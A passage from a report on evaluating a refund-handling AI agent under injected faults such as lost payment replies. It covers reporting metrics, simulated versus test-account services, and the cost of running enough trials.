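For each condition, the report should give the number of tasks and runs, how often the fault occurred, pass^1 and pass^4, and the difference from the clean condition, with an interval computed by resampling tasks. It should also use the combined oracle to count how many runs ended in each way.

An invented result for the lost-reply condition shows why. Suppose the agent handles 255 of 300 runs correctly, stops safely in 42 and pays twice in the other three. Its success rate is 85%, compared with 92% in the clean condition, and the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +1 percentage points. The drop in the success rate could be due to chance, but the three double payments are real failures. A reader who saw only the success rates could wrongly conclude that lost replies are harmless.

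### Simulated and live services

All 2,100 runs can use simulated services, which the tester can reset and make fail at an exact point. A simulated clock can also skip the 30-second waits. But the simulator behaves as its author expects the real services to behave. If the author wrongly assumes that the payment company keeps keys forever, or that a refund appears in a search immediately, an agent that passes in the simulator may still pay twice in the shop. Xu similarly warns that his results depend on the rules built into his own database.

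Many payment companies offer a test account that uses their real software without moving money. A proxy in front of the test account can let a refund go through and then discard the reply, so the tester can see how the company actually handles keys when a reply is lost. But the shop can't control delays inside the company's systems, and it may not be able to erase old test payments. A sensible compromise is to run the full plan in the simulator, repeat about 30 runs on the test account, and correct the simulator wherever its replies, error messages or delays differ from the test account's. Live refunds should come last, in small numbers and with a person approving each one.

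### Cost and benefit

In Gupta's experiment, 480 runs cost $0.12 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $9.77 with GPT-4o. At the GPT-4o price, 2,100 runs would cost about $43. The machine-learning agents described earlier cost $0.45 to $10.67 per run, so 2,100 runs would cost between $945 and about $22,400. For a cheap agent, writing the tasks, building the injector and reviewing trajectories would probably cost more than the runs.

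Detecting an average drop of 2 points instead of 12 would take about 1,100 tasks, which few shops could write. Lowering the bound on double payments from 1% to 0.1% is easier and would take about 2,700 more runs with a lost reply. Whether those runs are worthwhile depends on how often replies get lost. If one is lost each day, a 1% rate of double payments costs the shop $146 a year in $40 refunds, and a 0.1% rate costs about $15, so finding and fixing such a flaw would save at most $131 a year. The extra runs would cost about $55 at GPT-4o's price in that experiment, but $1,215 at $0.45 each.
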